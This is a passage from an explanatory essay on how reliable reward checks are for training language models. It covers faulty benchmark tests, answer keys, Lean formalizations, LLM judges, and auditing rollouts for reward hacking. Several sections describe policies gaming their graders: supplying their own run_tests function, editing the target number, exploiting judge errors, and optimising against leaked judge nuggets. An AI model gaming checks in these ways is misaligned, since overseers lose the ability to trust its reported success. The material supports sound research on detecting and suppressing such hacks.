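In Rajan's comparisons, some patches passed a project's tests but behaved differently from the reference on other inputs. A patch can also behave correctly everywhere and still not be what the project wanted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers have to read and extend the code for years afterward, and testing a program's output does not measure how easy that will be.

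METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. It considered this reasonable because people had screened the tasks for unfair tests. Two weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had published evidence that the screening had missed many unfair tests.

### Reference solutions and answer keys

SWE-bench checks every proposed fix for a task with tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 of them.

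OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description, and OpenAI's summary of the audit says that the faulty tests reject correct solutions.

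- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded details of one particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. The developer of one fix in SymPy, an algebra library, had repaired three bugs at once. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
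- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, since unfair tests are concentrated among tasks that a strong model fails. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Auditing tasks that a model fails is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. OpenAI had an interest in the result too, because unfair tests lower its models' scores. But anyone can open the diagram task and check the import line for themselves.

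Unfair tests can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named edit_only that isn't specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Passing such a task is better evidence of what was in the model's training data than of its skill.

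OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

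Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others.

Answer keys have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi cite reports of errors in the reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematics solutions. In one sample of database questions, 62% had annotation errors. Training a policy on keys that contained the model's own typical wrong answers lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked.

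### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to settling a question. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms for every input the statement covers. But as with *SpecGuard*'s certificates, acceptance doesn't show that the formal statement correctly translates the original problem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits the translations in five benchmarks that developers use to measure theorem-proving models. Its programs search each Lean statement for risky patterns, such as a division with no condition that the divisor is nonzero. They then try to prove that the risk cannot arise, and report a finding if the attempt fails. The programs reported 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of the benchmarks.

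Most of those are warnings that a person would have to look into. For 398 of them, the programs also produced a certificate that Lean can check, showing for example that the statement is false or that its assumptions contradict one another. Half of the 398 come from one dataset, ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model can "prove" a problem stated as an axiom by citing it. Different versions of a benchmark repeat many of the same problems, so neither total gives an error rate.

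The faults vary in kind and in effect.

- A missing assumption can make a true theorem false. One textbook exercise concerns a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version left out "finite-dimensional".
- Lean's arithmetic differs from a student's. On natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and it also gives 0 for 2 divided by 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore compile and mean something else.
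- A translation can drop part of the question. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, and its Lean version keeps only the inequality.
- Contradictory assumptions make a statement vacuous. "If A and B, then C" is true for any C when A and B can never hold together. One problem assumed that no number below N was a period of a sequence. In Lean's definition zero counts as a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never be true, and a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

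False statements in a benchmark lower a model's score, and weakened ones raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. The provers' pass rates were lower on the repaired version of a benchmark with weakened statements than on the original. One benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on the score can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

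A prover can expose a bad formal translation of a problem by finding a loophole in it. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind. Nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a geometry prover that uses the same effect more deliberately. The prover solved 12 of 14 benchmark problems and built counterexamples, verified by Lean, for the other two. The counterexamples showed which assumptions were missing, and once experts added them, the prover solved both problems.

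A mechanical test can also catch some vacuous statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a checker that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The project's developers added this check after a failure involving the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which describe the diffraction of light. They had been comparing the formal statement with the original by back-translation, which turns the Lean code back into ordinary language. The back-translation looked faithful, but it preserved two assumptions that could not both be true, and a reader would have had to notice the contradiction.

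No mechanical test catches a statement that is consistent and provable but doesn't match the problem it was meant to express. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for such mismatches in 92 problems with known answers. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to read them all.

Software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Fixing it was ordinary software maintenance, but the translation problem recurs with every new statement.

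### Human labels

People decide what the tests expect, which answers go into the key and whether a formal statement is faithful, so it matters how well they agree. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this under favorable conditions in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals spent about an hour on each question and its reference answer, and aimed for questions with one clear answer. Three annotators, who could see the reference answer, then graded each model's response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Annotators also graded answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. All three agreed on a definite verdict for 54% of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no majority verdict or a majority of "not sure".

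Harder material gives similar results. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had two people grade a model's analyses of possible security holes in code. The graders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing a judge with a set of labels cannot show that the judge is much more reliable than the labels, so an auditor who reports a judge's agreement with people also needs to report how well the people agreed with one another.

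Careful reviewers also make mistakes. Three experts had approved each of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in which later reviewers found faults. The later reviewers had the advantage of starting from failed attempts. When an attempt looks correct but fails, a reviewer knows to examine the line in the tests that rejected it. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked engineers to form their own judgment from the task, tests and reference solution before they read the automated analysis, because a reviewer who starts from a model's confident explanation may only check that it sounds right.

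### Evidence shown to the judge

When no trusted check can replace the judge, an auditor can still give the judge something trustworthy to compare the output with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to give a cost. A judge given only this reply flagged no problems in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

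A reader can confirm this objection by looking up the passage. The judge could not detect the error because it did not have the passages, and a cautious refusal is the right reply when the information really is missing.

Giving judges the source document improved their accuracy far more than using a more expensive judge. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

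The judge found 90.8% of errors when it saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, and 92.7% when it saw the whole source, but it raised more false alarms with the excerpts. Giving it an unrelated document of the same length raised false alarms on correct answers by 69% compared with giving it no document.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can also make a model's answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers after reading a report from a judge that had not seen the user's requirements. A program checked the answers and found that the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was only told to revise, the share rose to 87%, and when it was given a correct list of the failed requirements, the share rose to 90%. A policy trained on rewards from such a judge would receive similarly misleading signals many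 thousands of times.

A judge can also be given a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues had judges pick the correct one of two answers and compared their choices with experts' choices. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
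|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without help, the judge was reliable mainly where it already knew the answer. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference made it less reliable, much as adding an unreliable judge to a chain does. Giving it the expert's answer fixed most of the problem, and the answer's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. Agreement was nearly as high with GPT-4o answers that people had checked and confirmed (0.61) as with the experts' answers (0.69). When people altered the experts' answers to contain a mistake, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 reached with no reference. Few benchmark users check whether the reference answers are correct. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, the older benchmark in the study, and 15 of the 40 that the researchers examined were wrong or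 had faulty reasoning.

All the judges in that study date from 2024, and a current model would answer more of the questions correctly. But developers train new policies on tasks at the edge of what current models can do, and those are the tasks a judge of the same generation is least likely to solve.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if the question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on news summaries, where it looked for sentences that the article did not support, and on factual questions with one right answer.

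| Shown to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| The source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| A correct reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Both | 61.8% | 90.3% |

For the factual questions, the reference was the best evidence available, partly because a correct answer simply repeats it. For the summaries, the reference was useless alone, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated sentences as unsupported when the reference summary left them out, even though the article supported them. This result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, though two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down from their theory and then tested met the thresholds they had set.

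A model judge can fail even when it has all the relevant information. In the security study, Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the code, the analysis under review, its conclusion and the reference answer, and took a majority vote. On analyses by a small DeepSeek model, the vote matched the human label in 42% of cases, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a text string, which mark where the string ends, would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted this claim, but it is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Running the program on such a string would have shown the mistake. When a stricter rubric required quotations from the code, the judges rejected almost everything.

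A judge's evidence also has to come from outside the system it judges. In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz warns about judging prompts that closely resemble the prompt that produced the output. If one model writes a report from the instruction "cover the main risks" and another grades it on whether it covers the main risks, both may overlook the same risk, and the report will still score high. Dietz says that rewording the prompt can't fix this. That seems too strong as a general claim, since judges without a reference did well on questions they could answer. But her point holds in the cases that matter most to an auditor, where the judge and the author lack the same knowledge.

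Dietz's remedy is to have people who know the subject list the specific facts that a good answer must contain, which she calls nuggets. The model then only has to check whether each nugget appears in the answer. The list works only while it stays secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified their own question-answering system to produce what an LLM judge would reward. The system earned near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the nuggets, had leaked or were predictable. A policy in training has some of this advantage without any leak, because each reward carries a little information about what is on the list.

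### From specification to intention

Each of these checks ends the regress for one question at a time. Running the n//2 program on [1,2,3,4] shows that it returns 3, so that fact needs no further judge. Someone still has to decide whether 3 is acceptable and record that decision as an expected result, a reference solution, a definition or a rubric.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification even when the specification isn't what the designer wanted. One common definition calls a number a median of a list if at least half of the elements are no larger than it and at least half are no smaller. For [1,2,3,4], every number from 2 to 3 satisfies this definition. The n//2 program always returns such a number, so someone could prove in Lean that it is correct for every nonempty list, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. That is a much stronger result than passing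 300 tests, but the program would still be wrong for a designer who wants 2.5.

A good check puts the definition of correctness where people can find it and object to it. In this proof, the definition is a single line. Anyone can try it on [1,2,3,4], see that it allows 3, and propose a stricter one that requires the average of the two middle elements, under which the proof fails. An LLM judge asked whether the program "computes the median correctly" also has to choose between 3 and 2.5, but it does so while reading the program and may choose differently for the next one.

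An essay can't be checked by running a test. Suppose a policy is learning to use three supplied sources to write short history essays on whether railways caused English cities to grow in the nineteenth century. A teacher writes a ten-point rubric, with two points for taking a clear position, three for using the sources accurately, two for answering an objection and three for an argument that supports the position.

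Some of this can still rest on something firmer than a judge's opinion. A program can confirm that every quotation appears in a source. A judge given the relevant passages can assess whether the essay represents them fairly and cite the passage when it objects. An example essay by a historian would probably be poor evidence, because it is one acceptable essay among many, like the reference summaries. A short list of facts chosen by the historian would serve better, such as that some cities were growing quickly before the first railway opened. The judge would then only have to check whether the essay includes them.

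No trusted check settles whether an essay's argument supports its position. The teacher and a colleague can each mark a sample of essays, then compare their marks with each other's and with the judge's. If the two agree on four essays in five, a judge that agrees with either of them that often has done as well as this comparison can show. Judges differ a good deal in accuracy on this kind of question. Gupta and Joshi report balanced accuracies between 55.65% and 84.81% across 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items.

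As the medical rubrics showed, a better judge cannot correct the wrong criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it gradually. In another, rubrics written without a reference answer produced a weaker policy on HealthBench than rubrics written with one (32.0 against 35.9). The teacher cannot learn from an experiment whether answering an objection is worth two points or four, because that depends on what the essays are for.

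The rubric does help the teacher notice when its criteria are wrong. Suppose the policy starts adding the sentence "Some people disagree, but they are mistaken" to every essay. If the judge returned only a mark out of ten, the teacher would see marks rise and might not know why. With a separate mark for each criterion, the teacher can see that the rise is under "answers an objection" and find the cause by reading the high-scoring essays. The teacher can then change the criterion to require an answer to the strongest objection found in the three sources. Someone must then decide which objection is strongest, and it is better for the teacher to name it in the rubric, where the colleague can dispute it, than to let the judge choose one for each essay.

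## How far a small number of trusted checks can go

The teacher with the essay rubric might mark fifty essays a week, while a policy in training can generate 25,000 rollouts for a single update. Full test suites, proofs and specialists are usually too slow or expensive to use on every rollout. Auditors therefore have a cheap judge read every rollout and use a small number of trusted checks to correct it.

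### Correcting a judge's average

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the share of outputs it approves to the share that is correct. Rearranging the straight-line formula for a noisy reward gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ J

where J, as before, is 1 minus the two error rates. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

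The LLM verifier from the MATH-500 comparison had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, which gives a J of 0.502. If it approves 70% of a policy's answers, the share that are actually correct is (0.70 − 0.336) ÷ 0.502, or 72.5%. The correction is small only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel when about that share of answers is correct. If only 20% were correct, the verifier would still approve 43.6% of all answers.

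Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. With a J of 0.502, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about two points in the result, and with a J of 0.1 it becomes ten.

The correction formula fails when the verifier's error rates change, as they do during training. Suppose the policy learns to trigger the verifier's mistakes, so that the false positive rate rises to 60% while the share of correct answers falls to 60%. The verifier then approves 74.3% of answers, and the formula, still using the old error rates, estimates that 81.0% are correct. The auditor would report a gain of more than eight points when accuracy had fallen by more than twelve. The formula occasionally returns a negative rate, which reveals the problem, but 81.0% looks plausible.

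Correcting for a judge's errors can also make a comparison less accurate than the raw verdicts, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. That judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. An auditor who measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them during training takes the same risk, because a policy at step 100 can differ from the same policy at step 500 as much as two separate models do.

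A safer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the judge's error rates. The auditor gets trusted labels for a random sample of the policy's current outputs and measures the difference between the judge's approval rate and the true rate in that sample. Suppose the judge approves 70% of 10,000 outputs. In a sample of 400 it approves 69%, while the trusted labels show that 72% are correct. The auditor adds the three-point difference to 70% and reports 73%. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version of this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. However, the method needs new labels for every new version of the policy.

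### How many labels a judge can save

Verdicts from a model judge are much cheaper than trusted labels, but they often can't replace most of the labels an auditor needs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved this for judges whose verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. Even unlimited verdicts from such a judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500.

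The proof covers yes-or-no scores, randomly chosen labels and any method that gives the right answer on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). Under the stated condition, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the verdicts can at most double that number.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts match the truth 90% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would have the same agreement rate, and its verdicts would not reduce the number of labels needed. The most useful judge with that agreement rate rejects every wrong answer and a ninth of the right ones, and its verdicts make each label only as useful as 1.8 labels without them. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge can replace.

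The MATH-500 verifier does not meet the condition, since it agrees with the truth 79% of the time at a true rate of 72.5%. The formula still gives a factor of only 1.31, so 1,000 labels combined with unlimited verdicts would be equivalent to about 1,310 labels alone.

When Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real judges on two benchmarks, it stayed below two except where the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger savings require a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. An extension of the theorem raises the ceiling from two to four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model. Such a judge is realistic only when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

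### Screening, then executing

The limit applies to estimating an average from randomly chosen outputs. An auditor who wants to find hacks can choose which outputs to check, and a mediocre judge is very useful for choosing them.

Suppose 10,000 rollouts have earned full reward and 200 of them are hacks. A judge reads them all, catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate rollouts.

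| | Hacks | Honest rollouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The auditor then runs a trusted check on the 670 flagged rollouts, for example by comparing each program with a reference solution on many new inputs, and confirms 180 hacks. Checking 670 randomly chosen rollouts would find about 13. Nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong, so the judge alone would be a poor basis for penalties, but the trusted check clears the honest rollouts.

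The auditor can find the 20 missed hacks only by also checking a sample of the rollouts that the judge did not flag. Without that sample, if the judge began to catch only half the hacks, the auditor would confirm 100 instead of 180 and might conclude that hacking had fallen.

Suppose the auditor also checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged rollouts. This sample would contain 0.6 hacks on average with the original judge and about three with the deteriorated one. Each hack in the sample stands for about 31 among all the unflagged rollouts. The estimate is crude, because a sample with no hacks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 90 missed ones. But the total of 970 checks is less than a tenth of the 10,000 needed to check everything.

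An auditor can also use a small sample to decide which verifiers to repair. Gupta and Joshi report in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that examining 16 programs per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these undeserved rewards.

### Choosing which rollouts to audit during training

During training, the auditor can also change a hack's reward before it affects the policy. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to do this with a limited number of trusted checks.

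Li and colleagues used two environments, each with a check that is easy to run but that a policy can fool. The first consisted of LeetCode programming problems. Its grader ran a function called run_tests if the submission supplied one, so the policy could write its own tests. The trusted check was the problem's real test suite. In the second, Countdown-Code, the policy had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it could change the target in its solution file. The trusted check compared the expression with the original numbers and target. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the first and Qwen2.5-3B on the second for 40 steps, starting when about a quarter of the rollouts were already hacks.

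Their method audits the groups with the fewest passing rollouts first. It checks every pass in a group before moving to the next, and stops after checking a fixed share of all passes, 33% for LeetCode and 28% for Countdown-Code. GRPO gives a pass a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass, so catching a hack in a group with few passes prevents a larger update toward hacking. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, each of four passes has 1.68, and each of eight has 0.97.

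### Why a caught hack should score below a failure

Let a be the reward for a pass and b the reward for a failure. Giving a caught hack the reward b, which is the obvious choice, can fail to train the policy away from hacking. Suppose all the passes in a group are hacks and the auditor catches every one. Every sample in the group then gets b, so every advantage is zero, and the update moves the policy neither toward the hack nor away from it.

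Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack 2b − a, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. With rewards of 1 and 0, a caught hack gets −1. In a group whose passes are all hacks, this exactly reverses the push:

1. Each rollout's reward changes from r to 2b − r. A hack goes from a to 2b − a, and a failure stays at 2b − b = b.
2. The group mean therefore changes from m to 2b − m.
3. A rollout's distance from the mean was r − m and is now (2b − r) − (2b − m) = −(r − m).
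4. The standard deviation stays the same, because it depends only on the sizes of those distances. Every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign.

In the LeetCode environment, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so a caught hack received −2.5. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, the mean reward before the audit is 1.25, so the hacks are 2.25 above it and the failures are 0.75 below. After the audit catches all four hacks, the mean is −0.25, so the hacks are 2.25 below it and the failures are 0.75 above.

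If a group also contains correct solutions, the reversal is no longer exact, but a caught hack still has the lowest reward. In the median group from the first section, the four n//2 programs had an advantage of +0.58. Lowering their reward to 0 after an audit would change this to −1.00, the same as for a crash. Lowering it to −1 would change the advantage to −1.51 and put the crashes at −0.30. A reward of −1 may be too harsh, because the n//2 program is closer to a correct solution than a crash is. In both of the study's environments, the hacks bypassed the task entirely, so the results do not show how the penalty affects a policy that makes honest mistakes.

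The penalty also has no effect once all sixteen programs in a group are n//2, because they all receive −1 and every advantage is still zero. Audits therefore have to begin while the group still contains other programs.

### What the audits achieved

The table shows the share of hacks among LeetCode rollouts in the last ten training steps. Where it gives a range, the researchers repeated the training with at least three random seeds.

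| Passes that the auditor checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hack rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | No correction | 53.4% |
| All | b | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| All | 2b − a | 0% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes at each step | b | 46.4% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes at each step | 2b − a | 0.04% |
| A third, from groups with the fewest passes | 2b − a | 0% to 0.2% |
| A third, from random groups | 2b − a | 36.3% to 51.7% |
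| A third, chosen one by one at random | 2b − a | 45.6% to 55.8% |

Checking a third of the passes at random hardly helped even with the harsher penalty, and checking the best groups hardly helped with the milder one. The successful method combined the best groups with the harsher penalty. It also used about half as many trusted checks as random audits, because its budget was a share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once the hacks disappeared. On new problems, policies trained with random group audits hacked 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for the successful method. A comparison on Countdown-Code gave a similar result, with 50.1% hacks for random groups and 0.08% for the groups with the fewest passes.

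The audits needed a minimum budget to be useful. When the auditor checked 10% of the passes, hacking ended at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking 20% kept it below 0.3%. Li and colleagues tried to make up for the smaller budget with a much larger penalty of −11.5. Hacking fell to about 2% midway through the run, then rose again. Multiplying each audit's effect on the advantages by 3.1 did work at 10%, though they tried it in only one run.

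An auditor can estimate in advance whether an audit budget is large enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, applied the planned audits and added up the advantages that the hacks would still have. A positive total predicts that hacking will persist, and a negative total predicts that it will disappear. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand. The total's sign was more informative than its size, since a plan with a more negative total sometimes trained a worse policy.

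An alternative is to audit passes at random and make the corrections larger. If the auditor checks 28% of the passes, dividing each correction by 0.28 gives the right update on average. On Countdown-Code, this meant that a caught hack received −5.94. These audits suppressed hacking, but the resulting policies scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than those trained with the new method. Auditing every pass gave almost the same accuracy as the new method, so the loss came from the randomness of the corrections.

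These experiments used small models and short runs, and it would have been practical to run the trusted checks on everything. Li and colleagues also assumed that the trusted check had no blind spots for the policy to exploit. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also stops working when most hacks are in groups where nearly everything passes, as happened in their runs with the milder penalty.

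### How often to use a perfect verifier

Another way to limit the number of trusted checks is to use them for every rollout, but only on some training steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this with its planted errors by replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, so the policy learned more slowly but kept improving. With the "python" error, which destroys the policy's accuracy, using it on every tenth step only slightly postponed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

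The difference probably comes from how the faulty verifier affects training on the remaining steps. In a plateau, it approves nearly everything, so those steps have little effect and the occasional step with a perfect verifier determines the direction of training. In a collapse, it pushes the policy the wrong way, and one good step in ten is not enough to correct that.

In most cases, the policy learned to include the trigger and also solve the problem correctly, so the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. A policy trained this way could appear fixed while the perfect verifier was in use, then start getting worse once it was removed.

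### Checking a policy that grades itself

Trusted checks matter most when a policy's own answers determine its rewards. One such method rewards every rollout that gives the most common answer in its group. This needs no labels and can work for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers varied and seldom matched a wrong majority. Longer training usually makes the answers more uniform. In one run, the share of correct rewards dropped from roughly 80% to 48% over some 260 steps, even though the reward itself went on climbing. In another, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

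*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but uses Lean to check the result. For each group of rollouts, the system translates the problem and the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Attempting one proof per group takes much less computation than attempting one for every distinct answer.

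A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the proof may be too hard to find. Rewarding the majority would bring back the original problem, and giving every rollout zero would give the policy nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize the majority answer and reward the others, giving larger rewards to those that several rollouts share. Suppose that of sixteen rollouts, eight answer 12, five answer 15 and three answer 20. With the penalty strength set to 1, each rollout that answered 12 gets −0.25, each that answered 15 gets +0.30, and each that answered 20 gets +0.16, so the sixteen rewards sum to zero. If 12 was right but hard to prove, this update pushes the policy away from the right answer.

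Chen and colleagues' method nearly matched training on the true answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the three models Chen and colleagues trained averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with true rewards. They also report that the proof system had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, presumably because the formal statement did not match the problem.

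Some much weaker outside checks can still help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a check was right in only 25% to 39% of the cases it approved, yet using it to give some votes extra weight improved training for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same check to discard answers made the results worse.

An auditor can also obtain true answers for some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which problems to choose. According to Gupta and Joshi, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

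Obtaining a true answer is useful only if it changes the rewards. Suppose nine of sixteen rollouts answer 12 and four answer 15. Obtaining the true answer changes nothing if it is 12, but if it is 15, the reward moves from the nine rollouts to the four. Wang and colleagues measure this change by comparing the advantages under the majority answer with those under the true answer, and call the difference the corrective advantage gap. The auditor cannot calculate the gap before obtaining the true answer, so their method has to predict it.

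Li and colleagues tested how much perfect predictions would help on Countdown-Code by letting a program see all the true labels and choose the groups with the largest gaps. The program suppressed hacking as effectively as their own method did. It used 648 checks instead of 1,403, mostly because it skipped the groups that an audit would not have changed.
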